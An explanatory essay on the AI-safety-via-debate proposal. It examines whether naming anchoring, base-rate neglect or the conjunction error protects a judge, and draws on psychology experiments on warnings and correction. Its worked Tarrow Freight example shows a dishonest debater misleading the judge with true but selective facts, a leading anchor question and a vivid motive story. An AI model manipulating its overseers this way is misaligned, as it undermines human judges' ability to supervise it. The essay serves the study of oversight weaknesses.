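# Can naming a bias protect a debate judge from deliberate probabilistic manipulation?

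## Debate before a judge and three errors in probability

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, working at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that systems trained to win such debates would learn to tell the truth. The method depends heavily on the judge, and people make well-known mistakes with probabilities. A debater defending a wrong answer can build an argument around one of these mistakes, and the opponent can then tell the judge which mistake the argument invites. Whether this warning improves the judge's decision is an empirical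 question.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and a debater who is right earns nothing unless it wins. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that practices against copies of itself should find that honest arguments win.

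Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact beforehand but can weigh each one once a debater states it. Nobody has to list every consideration about every destination, because two strong debaters will each raise the point that most damages the other's case.

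In the proposal, both debaters may choose the same answer, so nobody has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues fix the roles in advance. An honest debater argues for the true answer, and a dishonest debater argues for a false one using whatever persuades the judge. In their small trial, two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

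A good story cannot sway an image classifier or the judge in the theoretical argument for debate. Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes). They model this judge as limited but free of error, whereas human judges are limited and also make errors.

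### What the proposers feared about biased judges

In a section of the paper headed "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", Irving and colleagues discussed belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may have no argument that can change the judge's mind. They supposed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether people are above it. If people are below it, they suggested that it might help to take a majority vote of several judges, select people who judge well, or train judges.

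They also wrote that skilled debaters would probably try to shift the judge's belief bias in either direction. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen, and do harm if it is not. The rest of the discussion about naming a bias depends on that condition. The honest debater can use a turn to weaken the judge's error, but the dishonest debater has as many turns and as much skill to strengthen it. Elsewhere in the paper they sound more confident, suggesting that if an AI tried to talk the judge into something dangerous, its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. That works only if the judge can act on the disclosure.

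A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, listed "pointing out biases which might mislead the judge" as an ordinary debate move. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who will adjust for a bias on learning of it could end up with unbiased debates, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed could end up with worse ones. They call this only an intuition, and they asked social scientists to find out whether judges can set a bias aside when a debater highlights it, and whether debates about probability make it too easy to lie with statistics.

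In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. A debater who wants to name the judge's bias likewise has to guess which error, if any, the judge is making.

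Researchers still worry about systematic human error. It comes first among the problems in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a set of rhetorical manipulations, including anchoring, shifted people's verdicts toward the side using them.

### Three errors and two rules

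Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they considered beforehand, called the anchor. Someone who sees a used car advertised at $9,000 will tend to value it more highly than if it were advertised at $6,000, even after deciding that the seller wants too much. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed that plainly arbitrary numbers can produce the effect. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below it, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group given 10 and 45% in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

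A base rate is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone looks at the evidence on the particular case, and base-rate neglect means giving it too little weight. A shy, tidy man with a passion for detail sounds like a librarian, but there are many more farmers than librarians, and a sensible estimate has to take that into account. Bayes' rule states how. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence depends on how probable it was before, and on how much more often that evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

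P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H | E) reads "the probability of H given E", and P(H) is where the base rate enters. The same rule is shorter in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow this rule. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, whatever the sketch, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both groups answered 50% even for a sketch with no useful information, although people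 used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch.

The conjunction error is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone. A person makes it who thinks "it will rain on Saturday and they will cancel the match" more likely than "they will cancel the match". Every Saturday on which both things happen is also a Saturday on which they cancel the match, and this is all the conjunction rule amounts to:

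P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and was deeply concerned with discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

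Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to a debate argument. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by probability. For half of them, one possible finding was that he had killed an employee; for the others, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The version with the motive got the higher average rank, though he might have killed for other reasons. They conclude that an attorney who adds a guessed motive may make a case more persuasive, even though the addition can only lower its probability.

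### One dispute and four replies

Suppose the question is whether an invented trucking company, Tarrow Freight, has probably falsified its accounts, where "probably" means more likely than not. Of every 1,000 comparable companies, 20 falsify theirs. A screening program flags 80% of the companies that cheat and 10% of those that do not, and it has flagged Tarrow. Bayes' rule gives

P(fraud | flag) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

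On these figures the chance of fraud is about 14%, so the correct answer is "probably not". The dishonest debater, arguing for "probably", tells the judge: "Would you put the chance of fraud above or below 90%? This program catches eight cheats in ten, and it has flagged Tarrow. The company has a bank loan to renew in March. Picture a finance director who needs that loan and books April's sales early to get it."

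This is an exploit, an argument built to win through a known error in the judge's reasoning, and it uses all three errors. The opening question sets an anchor. Giving the catch rate without the base rate makes it easy for the judge to overlook how rare fraud is. Adding the finance director changes the claim from fraud to fraud by a particular person for a particular reason, which is less probable but easier to believe. The honest debater can reply in four ways.

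| Reply | What the honest debater says | What the judge gains |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarning | Before the opponent speaks: "You may hear a high percentage or a vivid story. Either can raise your estimate without being evidence." | A reason for caution, with nothing yet to apply it to |
| Bias-naming rebuttal | Afterwards: "That 90% is an anchor, and my opponent's argument neglects the base rate." | The name of the error, without its size |
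| Substantive rebuttal | "Out of 1,000 such companies the program flags 16 that cheat and 98 that don't. So 16 in 114 flagged companies are cheating, about 14%." | An estimate, and steps to check |
| Counter-anchor | "Would you put the chance above or below 1%?" | A second number, pulling the other way |

A debater can mix these, for example by naming the bias within a substantive rebuttal. The distinction matters because only the substantive rebuttal contains information about Tarrow or similar companies. One reason a warning or a label may fail is that it doesn't tell the judge how far to adjust. If the exploit has brought the judge to 70%, a judge who hears the word "anchor" may well agree that 70% is too high but still not know whether to lower the estimate to 50% or to 5%.

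The counter-anchor moves the judge in a definite direction and may leave the estimate close to 14%. But it relies on the same error that the dishonest debater exploited, and it would have moved the estimate just as far if the true figure had been 60%. A dishonest debater arguing that a guilty company is innocent could use it word for word.

### Why there may be no false statement to point at

The dishonest debater said nothing false about Tarrow, so an opposing debater has no lie to refute. The program catches eight cheats in ten, it flagged the company, and the loan is real. The remark about 90% is a question, and the debater presented the finance director only as someone the judge could imagine.

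This complicates the 2018 proposal, in which a debater need only point out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues saw that this rule is harder to apply when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, since a weak piece is a flaw only if the debater oversells it. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent could attack overconfidence, and said that experiments would have to show whether such debates work. Stating confidence would help little in the Tarrow case, because the 80% is accurate and a question makes no claim in which to state confidence.

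Irving and colleagues also described a purer version of the problem, in which a dishonest debater predicting the outcome of a random process can choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. A story of ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of being entirely true, yet an opponent who challenges any single step will lose the exchange. The honest debater can sometimes find a measure on which the whole story looks odd, but Irving and colleagues doubted that one always exists and left the problem open.

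Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, went further and removed both lying and bias from the game. In their mathematical model the debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge updates on each by Bayes' rule without mistakes, but has patience for a limited number. If the answer depends on just one fact more than each debater has turns to reveal, the verdict can be as wrong as it is possible to be. Part of the trouble is that the judge treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. When the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both where the hypothesis is true and where it is false, the model reduces to a sum:

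log odds after the debate = log odds before + weight of fact 1 + weight of fact 2 + …

Here the weight of a fact is the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). A debater can distort the total by leaving terms out, even if every term they state is correct. The dishonest debater in the Tarrow dispute left out the base rate, which is the first term on the right. Kovařík and Carey mention a second debate, over whether a debater is arguing fairly, as a possible remedy. An honest debater who names a bias starts such a debate, which Kovařík and Carey warn may be harder to judge than the original question.

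The honest debater can prove more about some errors than others. Applying the conjunction rule requires no data, because fraud by a desperate finance director cannot be more probable than fraud. But this shows the judge only that the detailed story is no more likely than the plain accusation, and the judge may still think the plain accusation very likely.

Bayes' rule is just as certain, but its inputs can be disputed. The opponent can reply that trucking companies with a loan to renew are not typical companies and that 20% of them cheat. Replacing 2% with 20% in the formula raises the chance that Tarrow is a fraud from 14% to 67%, which reverses the verdict. The debaters are then arguing about which group Tarrow belongs to, and naming the bias doesn't settle that.

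When the judge's error is anchoring, the honest debater cannot point to a broken rule. Tversky and Kahneman write that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probability of an event but "merely imposes constraints" on how probabilities relate to one another. An estimate of 60% breaks none of those constraints, whether the judge reached it by weighing the evidence or by adjusting down from an anchor of 90%.

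## What a judge must do after a bias is named

A judge who hears "that 90% is an anchor" has several steps to take before reaching a better estimate. The psychologists Wilson and Brekke (1994) studied what they called mental contamination, meaning unwanted influences on judgment that people do not notice or cannot control, and set out the conditions for removing one. Applied to a debate, they come to five:

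- The judge accepts that the anchor has moved this particular estimate.
- The judge wants to undo the effect.
- The judge knows whether the estimate is now too high or too low.
- The judge knows by how much.
- The judge is able to make the adjustment.

A debater who only names the bias draws the judge's attention to it and may convey the direction.

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, describe a similar sequence, the flexible correction model. People look for a possible bias, identify its source, form a theory of its direction and size, and then correct for it if they are willing and able. Their theory may be wrong, so they can correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction, or correct an unbiased judgment. Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000), in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*, apply the model to jury instructions.

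Under this model, asking the judge to think harder is no substitute for pointing out the bias. Petty and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pleasant mood made students favor an advertised product, whether or not they had reason to think about it carefully. Among the students who did think carefully, the mood made their thoughts about the product more favorable.

### Accepting the charge and wanting to act on it

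A judge may agree that anchors influence people in general but deny that this one had any effect. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. A smaller gap remained when students in another class compared themselves with their classmates. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that found the same tendency in children.

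Another of their experiments comes closer to the judge's position, because participants read about a bias just after showing it. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits, including dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves above average, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) expected a less flattering result. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and 13% of the 79 thought they had been too modest. Some of them may have been right, since a particular person may not share a tendency that most people have. A judge accused of anchoring can likewise reply that the bias is common but didn't affect their decision.

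*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two reasons for the blind spot besides vanity. People look inward for signs of bias and find few, because most bias operates outside awareness. They also assume they see the world as it is, so they suspect bias in anyone who disagrees. A judge who doesn't remember thinking about 90% while settling on 60% may conclude that the 90% figure didn't affect the estimate.

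The blind spot does not cover every failing. Students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination or to underestimating how long a task will take, which people discover when the deadline passes. Among 76 airport travelers, the effect appeared for biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but not for those they eventually notice. The unnoticed biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so it is hard to tell whether awareness or embarrassment explains the effect. Pronin and colleagues did not test anchoring or the conjunction error, but if awareness is what matters, judges would probably resist a charge of anchoring more. A judge never learns what they would have estimated without the anchor, whereas one who has rated "A and B" as more likely than A can see both numbers on the page.

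A judge who accepts the charge of bias must still be motivated to correct for it. Petty and colleagues had students at Ohio State University read a speech in favor of compulsory final-year exams. The speaker had worked at the rival University of Michigan, and in an interview either praised Ohio State's students or disparaged them. Before the students gave their opinion of the exams, the researchers told some of them to set aside their feelings about the speaker. Midway through one experiment, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State's previously undefeated team. Students who took part after the match reported making less effort to ignore their feelings, and the instruction had no effect on them. The comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that a judge who strongly dislikes a debater may see no reason to correct for that dislike.

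### How much to subtract

Suppose the judge accepts the charge and wants to correct the estimate. Let E be the estimate the judge would have reached unaided, A the anchor, and w the pull, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the anchor draws the estimate toward itself. In a simple linear model, the judge's actual estimate J is a weighted average:

J = (1 − w)E + wA

Take E = 30%, A = 80% and w = 0.3. Then

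J = 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 45%

The anchor has raised the judge's estimate by 15 percentage points, or in general w(A − E), from 30% to 45%. A judge who hears about the bias and subtracts 5 points ends at 40%, and one who subtracts 25 ends at 20%. Both are still 10 points away from 30%, though either might feel that the problem is solved. A judge who subtracts more than 30 points, twice the size of the bias, ends further from 30% than if the debater had not named the bias.

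The judge knows J and can see A. Rearranging the formula gives the estimate to return to:

E = (J − wA) / (1 − w)

If the judge assumes that w is 0.1, the formula gives an unaided estimate of 41%. If w is 0.5, it gives 10%. Both pairs of values fit an anchor of 80% and an estimate of 45% as well as the correct pair does, so the judge cannot identify the correct pair from those two numbers alone. To make the right correction, the judge must know either w or E. A judge might know E after writing down an estimate before the anchor appeared.

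Even a perfect correction only restores E, which may be a bad estimate. A judge who neglected the base rate might have put the chance of fraud at Tarrow at 70% without any anchor. Removing the anchor returns that judge to 70%, but the correct answer on the stated figures is 14%.

When the judge only has to choose between "probably" and "probably not", a faulty correction matters if it leaves the estimate on the wrong side of 50%. The judge at 45% answers "probably not" whether they subtract 5 points or 25. But suppose E is 60% and that figure is correct. The same anchor and pull raise the estimate to 66%. A judge who then subtracts 25 points ends at 41% and gives the wrong verdict, while a judge who had not been warned would have stayed at 66% and given the right one.

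### Evidence of overcorrection

Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), reviewed experiments that drew people's attention to a biasing influence. Awareness removed the bias in some experiments, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. Longer training may work better than a single warning. Ginsburg's *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (2025) describes the research on teaching doctors about bias as mixed but tending to show a benefit.

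Some of the evidence for overcorrection in Wilson and Brekke's review comes from priming experiments, in which an idea already on someone's mind influences their next judgment. People who have been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realize that something arbitrary put kindness in their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the priming. Several well-known priming results have since failed to replicate, so this evidence is weaker than it looked in 1994. Meyers-Levy (1997) reports two experiments on product ratings that are also consistent with people overcorrecting when they try to remove the influence of context.

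Something similar can happen when people try to discard a piece of information. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which participants compared two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other also had two, plus a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants rated the second candidate higher, although the valid information about the two was the same. So if an honest debater persuades the judge to disregard an opponent's point, the judge may favor the honest debater more than if the point had never been made.

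Petty and colleagues got students to correct for a bias they did not have. In their second experiment, half of the 56 students were told that the proposed exams would start the following year, so they had reason to study the speech closely. Without an instruction to disregard the speaker, these students responded almost equally to the likable and dislikable speakers. With the instruction, they favored the exams more when the dislikable speaker had proposed them, apparently because they adjusted for an influence they expected to find. The other students were told that the exams were ten years away and had to remember a seven-digit number. They corrected about as much, so a moderate distraction did not stop people from adjusting. With about seven students in each condition, the size of these effects is very uncertain.

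### What the judge learns from each label

The three probability errors differ in how much guessing they leave to the judge.

| Error named | What the judge can work out | What the judge still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction error | "A and B" can be no more probable than A | The probability of A |
| Base-rate neglect | An answer from Bayes' rule, once the debaters agree on the inputs | The base rate, and how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and when it is false |
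| Anchoring | The estimate is probably too close to the anchor | The pull, or the unaided estimate |

A judge might estimate a 40% chance of fraud at Tarrow and a 55% chance of fraud there by a desperate finance director. The judge can correct this conjunction error without knowing how strongly the story affected them, because the second probability cannot exceed the first. If the 40% stands, the second figure must fall to 40% or lower. But the judge could also remove the inconsistency by raising the first figure to 55%, which would help the dishonest debater. The honest debater therefore has to defend the 40% as well as cite the rule.

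A judge who knows only that an estimate reflects base-rate neglect can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Only 2% of companies like Tarrow falsify their accounts, so a judge who took the program's 80% catch rate for the chance of fraud guessed far too high. If 90% of them did, the same guess would be too low, because Bayes' rule would give about 99%. But a judge who accepts the base rate and the program's two error figures can replace the old estimate with the result of Bayes' rule, without having to estimate the bias.

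A judge can also accept a substantive rebuttal, such as the calculation that 16 of the 114 flagged companies are cheating, without admitting to having been biased. The bias blind spot is therefore less of an obstacle to this kind of rebuttal than to one that names a bias. Naming "anchoring" gives the judge no such calculation, and experiments that warn people about anchors test how well people can use the warning.

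### Resistance and discrimination

A debater who warns the judge before the opponent speaks hopes to prevent the error instead of correcting it. The warning could make the judge harder to persuade in general, or better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones. Suppose judges normally accept 70% of sound arguments and 50% of misleading ones. If they accept 50% and 30% after a warning, they have become harder to persuade, but the gap is still 20 points. If they still accept 70% of sound arguments but only 30% of misleading ones, they have become better at telling the two apart.

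Psychologists have studied warnings about persuasion since the 1960s. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) conducted two meta-analyses of experiments in which people learned that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. They measured the effects in standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies with different scales.

People who were warned shifted toward the message's position before hearing it, by 0.37 on average across 20 results. Wood and Quinn suspect that people shifted early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift was larger when the warning named an expert as the message's source (0.71), and it nearly disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message (0.08). A debater who announces that a brilliant manipulator is about to speak might therefore help the opponent for a while.

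Once people had received the message, the effect reversed. Across 17 results, warned people were 0.38 less persuaded than unwarned people. But the message still had some effect. In the seven studies that allowed the comparison, warned people ended 0.21 closer to the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message.

Most of this resistance seems to have come from thinking about the issue. In experiments that varied how much was at stake, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 when the topic had immediate consequences for the participants and by almost nothing when it did not. Warnings also lost their effect if the experimenters distracted people before the message. But Wood and Quinn conclude that the thinking was one-sided: people rehearsed their own position and looked for objections to the other. If warnings helped people tell weak arguments from strong ones, they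 should protect more against the weak ones, but the strength of the arguments made no significant difference. There were so few studies, however, that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Petty and colleagues tested this directly in their first experiment, with 120 students. They varied the quality of the arguments for the exams and the likability of the speaker. They gave the instruction to disregard the speaker after the speech, when a debater would name a bias in rebuttal. The instruction removed the likable speaker's advantage. Strong arguments remained more persuasive than weak ones by about the same margin as without the instruction, so the students had discounted the speaker without becoming better at judging the arguments or dismissing them altogether.

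This is fairly encouraging for influences unrelated to the merits, such as a debater's charm or an arbitrary number, but less encouraging when an exploit uses real evidence. The screening program's flag does raise the chance of fraud at Tarrow from 2% to 14%, and a judge who dismisses the flag as part of the manipulation goes back to 2%.

The participants in Wood and Quinn's studies also differ from a debate judge because they had opinions to defend. When they resisted the message, they kept their existing view, right or wrong. A judge may start with no view and hears two debaters who are both trying to persuade, so general wariness could count against the honest debater as much as the dishonest one.

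## Warnings and rebuttals against anchoring

An anchor need not be part of a message like the ones Wood and Quinn's participants had to resist. A judge who agrees that a number is irrelevant may still give an estimate close to it. A warning therefore has to change how the judge arrives at an estimate, so its chance of working depends on how the anchor affects that estimate. Psychologists have offered three main explanations of this effect, which lead to different predictions about warnings.

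### Three explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe a later version by the psychologists Epley and Gilovich, in which the adjustment is a loop. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, moves some distance away if it isn't, and checks again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a judge would find any chance of fraud between 10% and 50% plausible. Starting from 90%, the judge stops at about 50%. Starting from 1%, the same judge stops at about 10%. In the simplest form of the model,

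total adjustment = number of steps × size of each step

If this is what happens, a warning should help, because the judge can take another step and usually knows which way to go.

Wanting to be accurate generally doesn't reduce anchoring. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, cite decades of experiments in which motivation failed to reduce it in the usual set-up, and quote a review by Chapman and Johnson, which concluded that "incentives reduce anchoring very little if at all". They propose that people may adjust away from an anchor and then back toward it, so effort helps more when a person is sure which direction to adjust. A rebuttal that names the bias can at least tell the judge that direction.

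People may also stop early because a large adjustment feels excessive. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. On this account, when an honest debater asks the judge to go from 70% to 14%, the judge may resist such a large change even after agreeing that 70% is too high.

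The psychologists Mussweiler and Strack proposed the second explanation, which concerns memory. To decide whether the chance of fraud is above or below 90%, a judge considers whether 90% could be right, and this brings to mind facts that fit a high figure. The judge remembers famous accounting scandals but not the many companies that passed their audits. By the time a warning arrives, the judge has already recalled a one-sided set of facts, and knowing this does not bring the missing ones to mind. A warning alone should therefore do little, but supplying the missing facts, or getting the judge to look for them, should help more.

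Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing what they believe. After thinking about 90%, a judge may feel that 40% is low. A judge who thinks fraud is unlikely but possible might then write "40%" for the same belief they would otherwise have written as "20%". Warning the judge to reconsider the evidence would not address this problem, because the judge has not misread the evidence.

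| Explanation | What the anchor changes | What a warning should do |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Where the judge starts looking for an answer | Help, by prompting the judge to move further |
| Selective recall | Which facts come to the judge's mind | Little, unless the judge goes looking for other facts |
| Shifted scale | Which number the judge attaches to a belief | Little, since the belief itself has not moved |

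### How little it takes to plant an anchor

The question "above or below 90%?" makes the judge compare the anchor with the answer, and most experimenters have introduced anchors this way. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) found that anchoring doesn't require this comparison. They had students at the University of Virginia copy an identification number of about 1,930 onto a questionnaire and later guess how many physicians the local phone book listed. A control group copied no number.

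The researchers also varied how closely the 549 students had to look at the number. They measured the effect on the students' guesses on a scale where 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. Noting the color of the ink had an effect of 0.16, deciding whether the number was greater than 1,920 or 1,940 had an effect of 0.29, and comparing it with the number of physicians had an effect of 0.48. Counting its digits made no reliable difference.

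In a further experiment, students copied out numbers for what they believed was a handwriting study, then guessed how many students at the university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Copying five pages of numbers in the 4,400s and 4,500s raised their guesses, but copying only one page did not. A number mentioned in passing may therefore do no harm. But any large figure that the judge has to study closely might raise the estimate, even if the dishonest debater never asks a suspicious question, and the honest debater then has nothing obvious to object to.

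In the phone-book experiment, 79% of the students given a number said that it had not affected their guess at all, yet their guesses averaged 322, compared with 221 in the control group. On average, students also thought that the number had influenced other people more than themselves, so the bias blind spot appeared here too.

### Telling people about the anchor

Wilson and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect, first by offering 58 students a dinner for two for the most accurate answer. For half of them, the prize depended on the phone-book question about physicians, and for the rest, on a question about varieties of rice. The number raised guesses about physicians just as much when the prize depended on those guesses as when it didn't. However, students competing on the physicians question thought the number affected them less than it affected other people, while those competing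 on the rice question thought it affected them more.

In the last experiment, the researchers used what they called "heavy-handed" warnings. They explained to students that a number in a person's head can influence later answers, gave an example, and asked them not to let this happen. The 408 students read different versions at different points. The researchers told some, correctly, that large numbers raise later estimates, and told others, falsely, that large numbers lower them. One group guessed before reading any warning and could then revise, which is roughly the position of a judge who hears a rebuttal naming the bias.

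| Group | What the students had read | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No number | No warning | 219 |
| Number, warned last | Nothing yet (first guess) | 745 |
| Number, warned before seeing it | Large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Number, warned before seeing it | This identification number may raise estimates | 539 |
| Number, warned after copying it | This identification number may raise estimates | 501 |
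| Number, warned before seeing it | Large numbers lower estimates (false) | 641 |

Every group given a number guessed significantly higher than the group given none, regardless of what the warning said or when it came. The students who could revise their first guess of 745 lowered it, but not by enough.

The linear model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the warnings achieved. An anchor of 1,930 that raises the average guess from 219 to 745 has a pull of

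w = (745 − 219) / (1,930 − 219) ≈ 0.31

The same calculation for the three groups with a true warning before the comparison gives a remaining pull of 0.16 to 0.19. In the earlier example, where a judge's unaided estimate is 30% and the anchor is 80%, the judge would estimate about 38% to 40% instead of 45%. That correction is useful but incomplete. It also may not be real, because the groups that were given a number did not differ significantly from one another in pairwise comparisons, and a few very high guesses can shift averages like these substantially.

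There is better evidence that students corrected their estimates in the direction the warning implied. Those who read that large numbers lower estimates guessed significantly higher than the three groups who read a true warning before making the comparison. They may only have been giving the answers the researchers seemed to want, though Wilson and colleagues doubt this because the answers were anonymous. The students could not check whether their warning was true, and a judge who relies on a debater for the direction of a bias has the same difficulty.

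Students given a number adjusted too little, rather than overcorrecting as people did in priming experiments. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people have a theory about how primed words affect them but none about how numbers do. It seems reasonable to people that thinking about kindness might color their impression of a stranger, but absurd that an identification number could affect their guess about physicians, so they see little to correct.

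The type of warning did not affect how much students thought the number had influenced them. On a scale where 5 meant no effect and 9 a great increase, their average rating was 5.23. Their ratings of its influence on other people did depend on the warning, and were highest (about 6) in the two groups that read it last. If an honest debater explains anchoring in rebuttal, the judge may therefore sincerely agree that it affects other people but hardly change the estimate.

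### Anchors that people supply themselves

In the studies by Wilson and colleagues, the experimenter supplied the anchor, as a dishonest debater would. People can also supply their own. When asked for the freezing point of vodka, many people start from 0°C, which they know is too high, and adjust downward. A debate judge might similarly start from 50% because there are two debaters, knowing that this is only a starting point.

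Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that self-generated anchors and anchors supplied by someone else involve different mental processes. People deliberately adjust from their own anchors, so a warning or a reward can make them adjust further. Supplied anchors work through selective recall, which neither a warning nor a reward should affect. Epley and Gilovich tested the claim about warnings by giving 48 people at a Boston-area train station six questions with each kind of anchor. The warning increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones.

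That result, which seemed to explain why earlier warnings had failed, has not held up. Smith and Norris's 2019 conference poster, *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, reports three replications with 599 people in total. The replications used the original questions and a warning about an estate agent who values a house by thinking of the last one she assessed. The three samples were students online, students in a laboratory, and local residents. With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, had no effect in another, and reduced it in the remaining one.

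Across the three samples combined, the warning accounted for 0.6% of the variation in adjustment from self-generated anchors. If warnings had no average effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. For supplied anchors, the warning accounted for 0.2% of the variation, and all three samples gave similar results.

*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications, with 657 participants in total, that tested whether anchoring is affected by a warning, a distracting mental task, or how much a person enjoys thinking. They found strong anchoring but no evidence that any of the three changed it, for either kind of anchor. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists another failed replication by Kroworsch and colleagues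 (2021), who concluded that their data count against the idea that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors.

Warnings did not measurably help against supplied anchors in the original experiment or the replications. They may still have a small benefit, as the averages in Wilson and colleagues' last experiment slightly suggest. But a debate judge has an extra reason to discount a warning, because it comes from someone who is trying to win, whereas the warnings in all these studies came from a researcher with no stake in the answer.

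### What remains of the explanations

Epley and Gilovich's account depended on a sharp distinction between the two kinds of anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues write that researchers have since dropped it, and that experiments by Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021) have falsified the selective-recall model. Röseler's team then tested insufficient adjustment. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should complete fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor.

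Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether time affects anchoring in four studies with 898 participants in all. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure, which was either about half or about twice the true length. High figures raised the estimates by 1,567 kilometers on average. One group had two minutes for 30 rivers and the other had unlimited time, but the anchor affected both about equally. The hurried group answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. The other three studies used different tasks and also found no effect of time. The researchers recommend discarding the current adjustment model, though they expect some other adjustment model to succeed.

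The explanation of anchoring most favorable to warnings has failed a direct test, and no other explanation has clearly replaced it. Without a working theory, the honest debater cannot say which kind of warning should work. A substantive rebuttal depends less on such a theory, because the base rate is relevant to Tarrow however anchoring works.

Two of the four studies had more hopeful results. The evidence of anchoring was mixed when people marked their answers on a visual scale, and the anchor had no effect when they only chose whether a grid held more *b*s or more *d*s. A debate judge picking a winner also chooses between two options. But telling letters apart quickly is very different from weighing a case, and a judge may well form an estimate first and choose the side closer to it.

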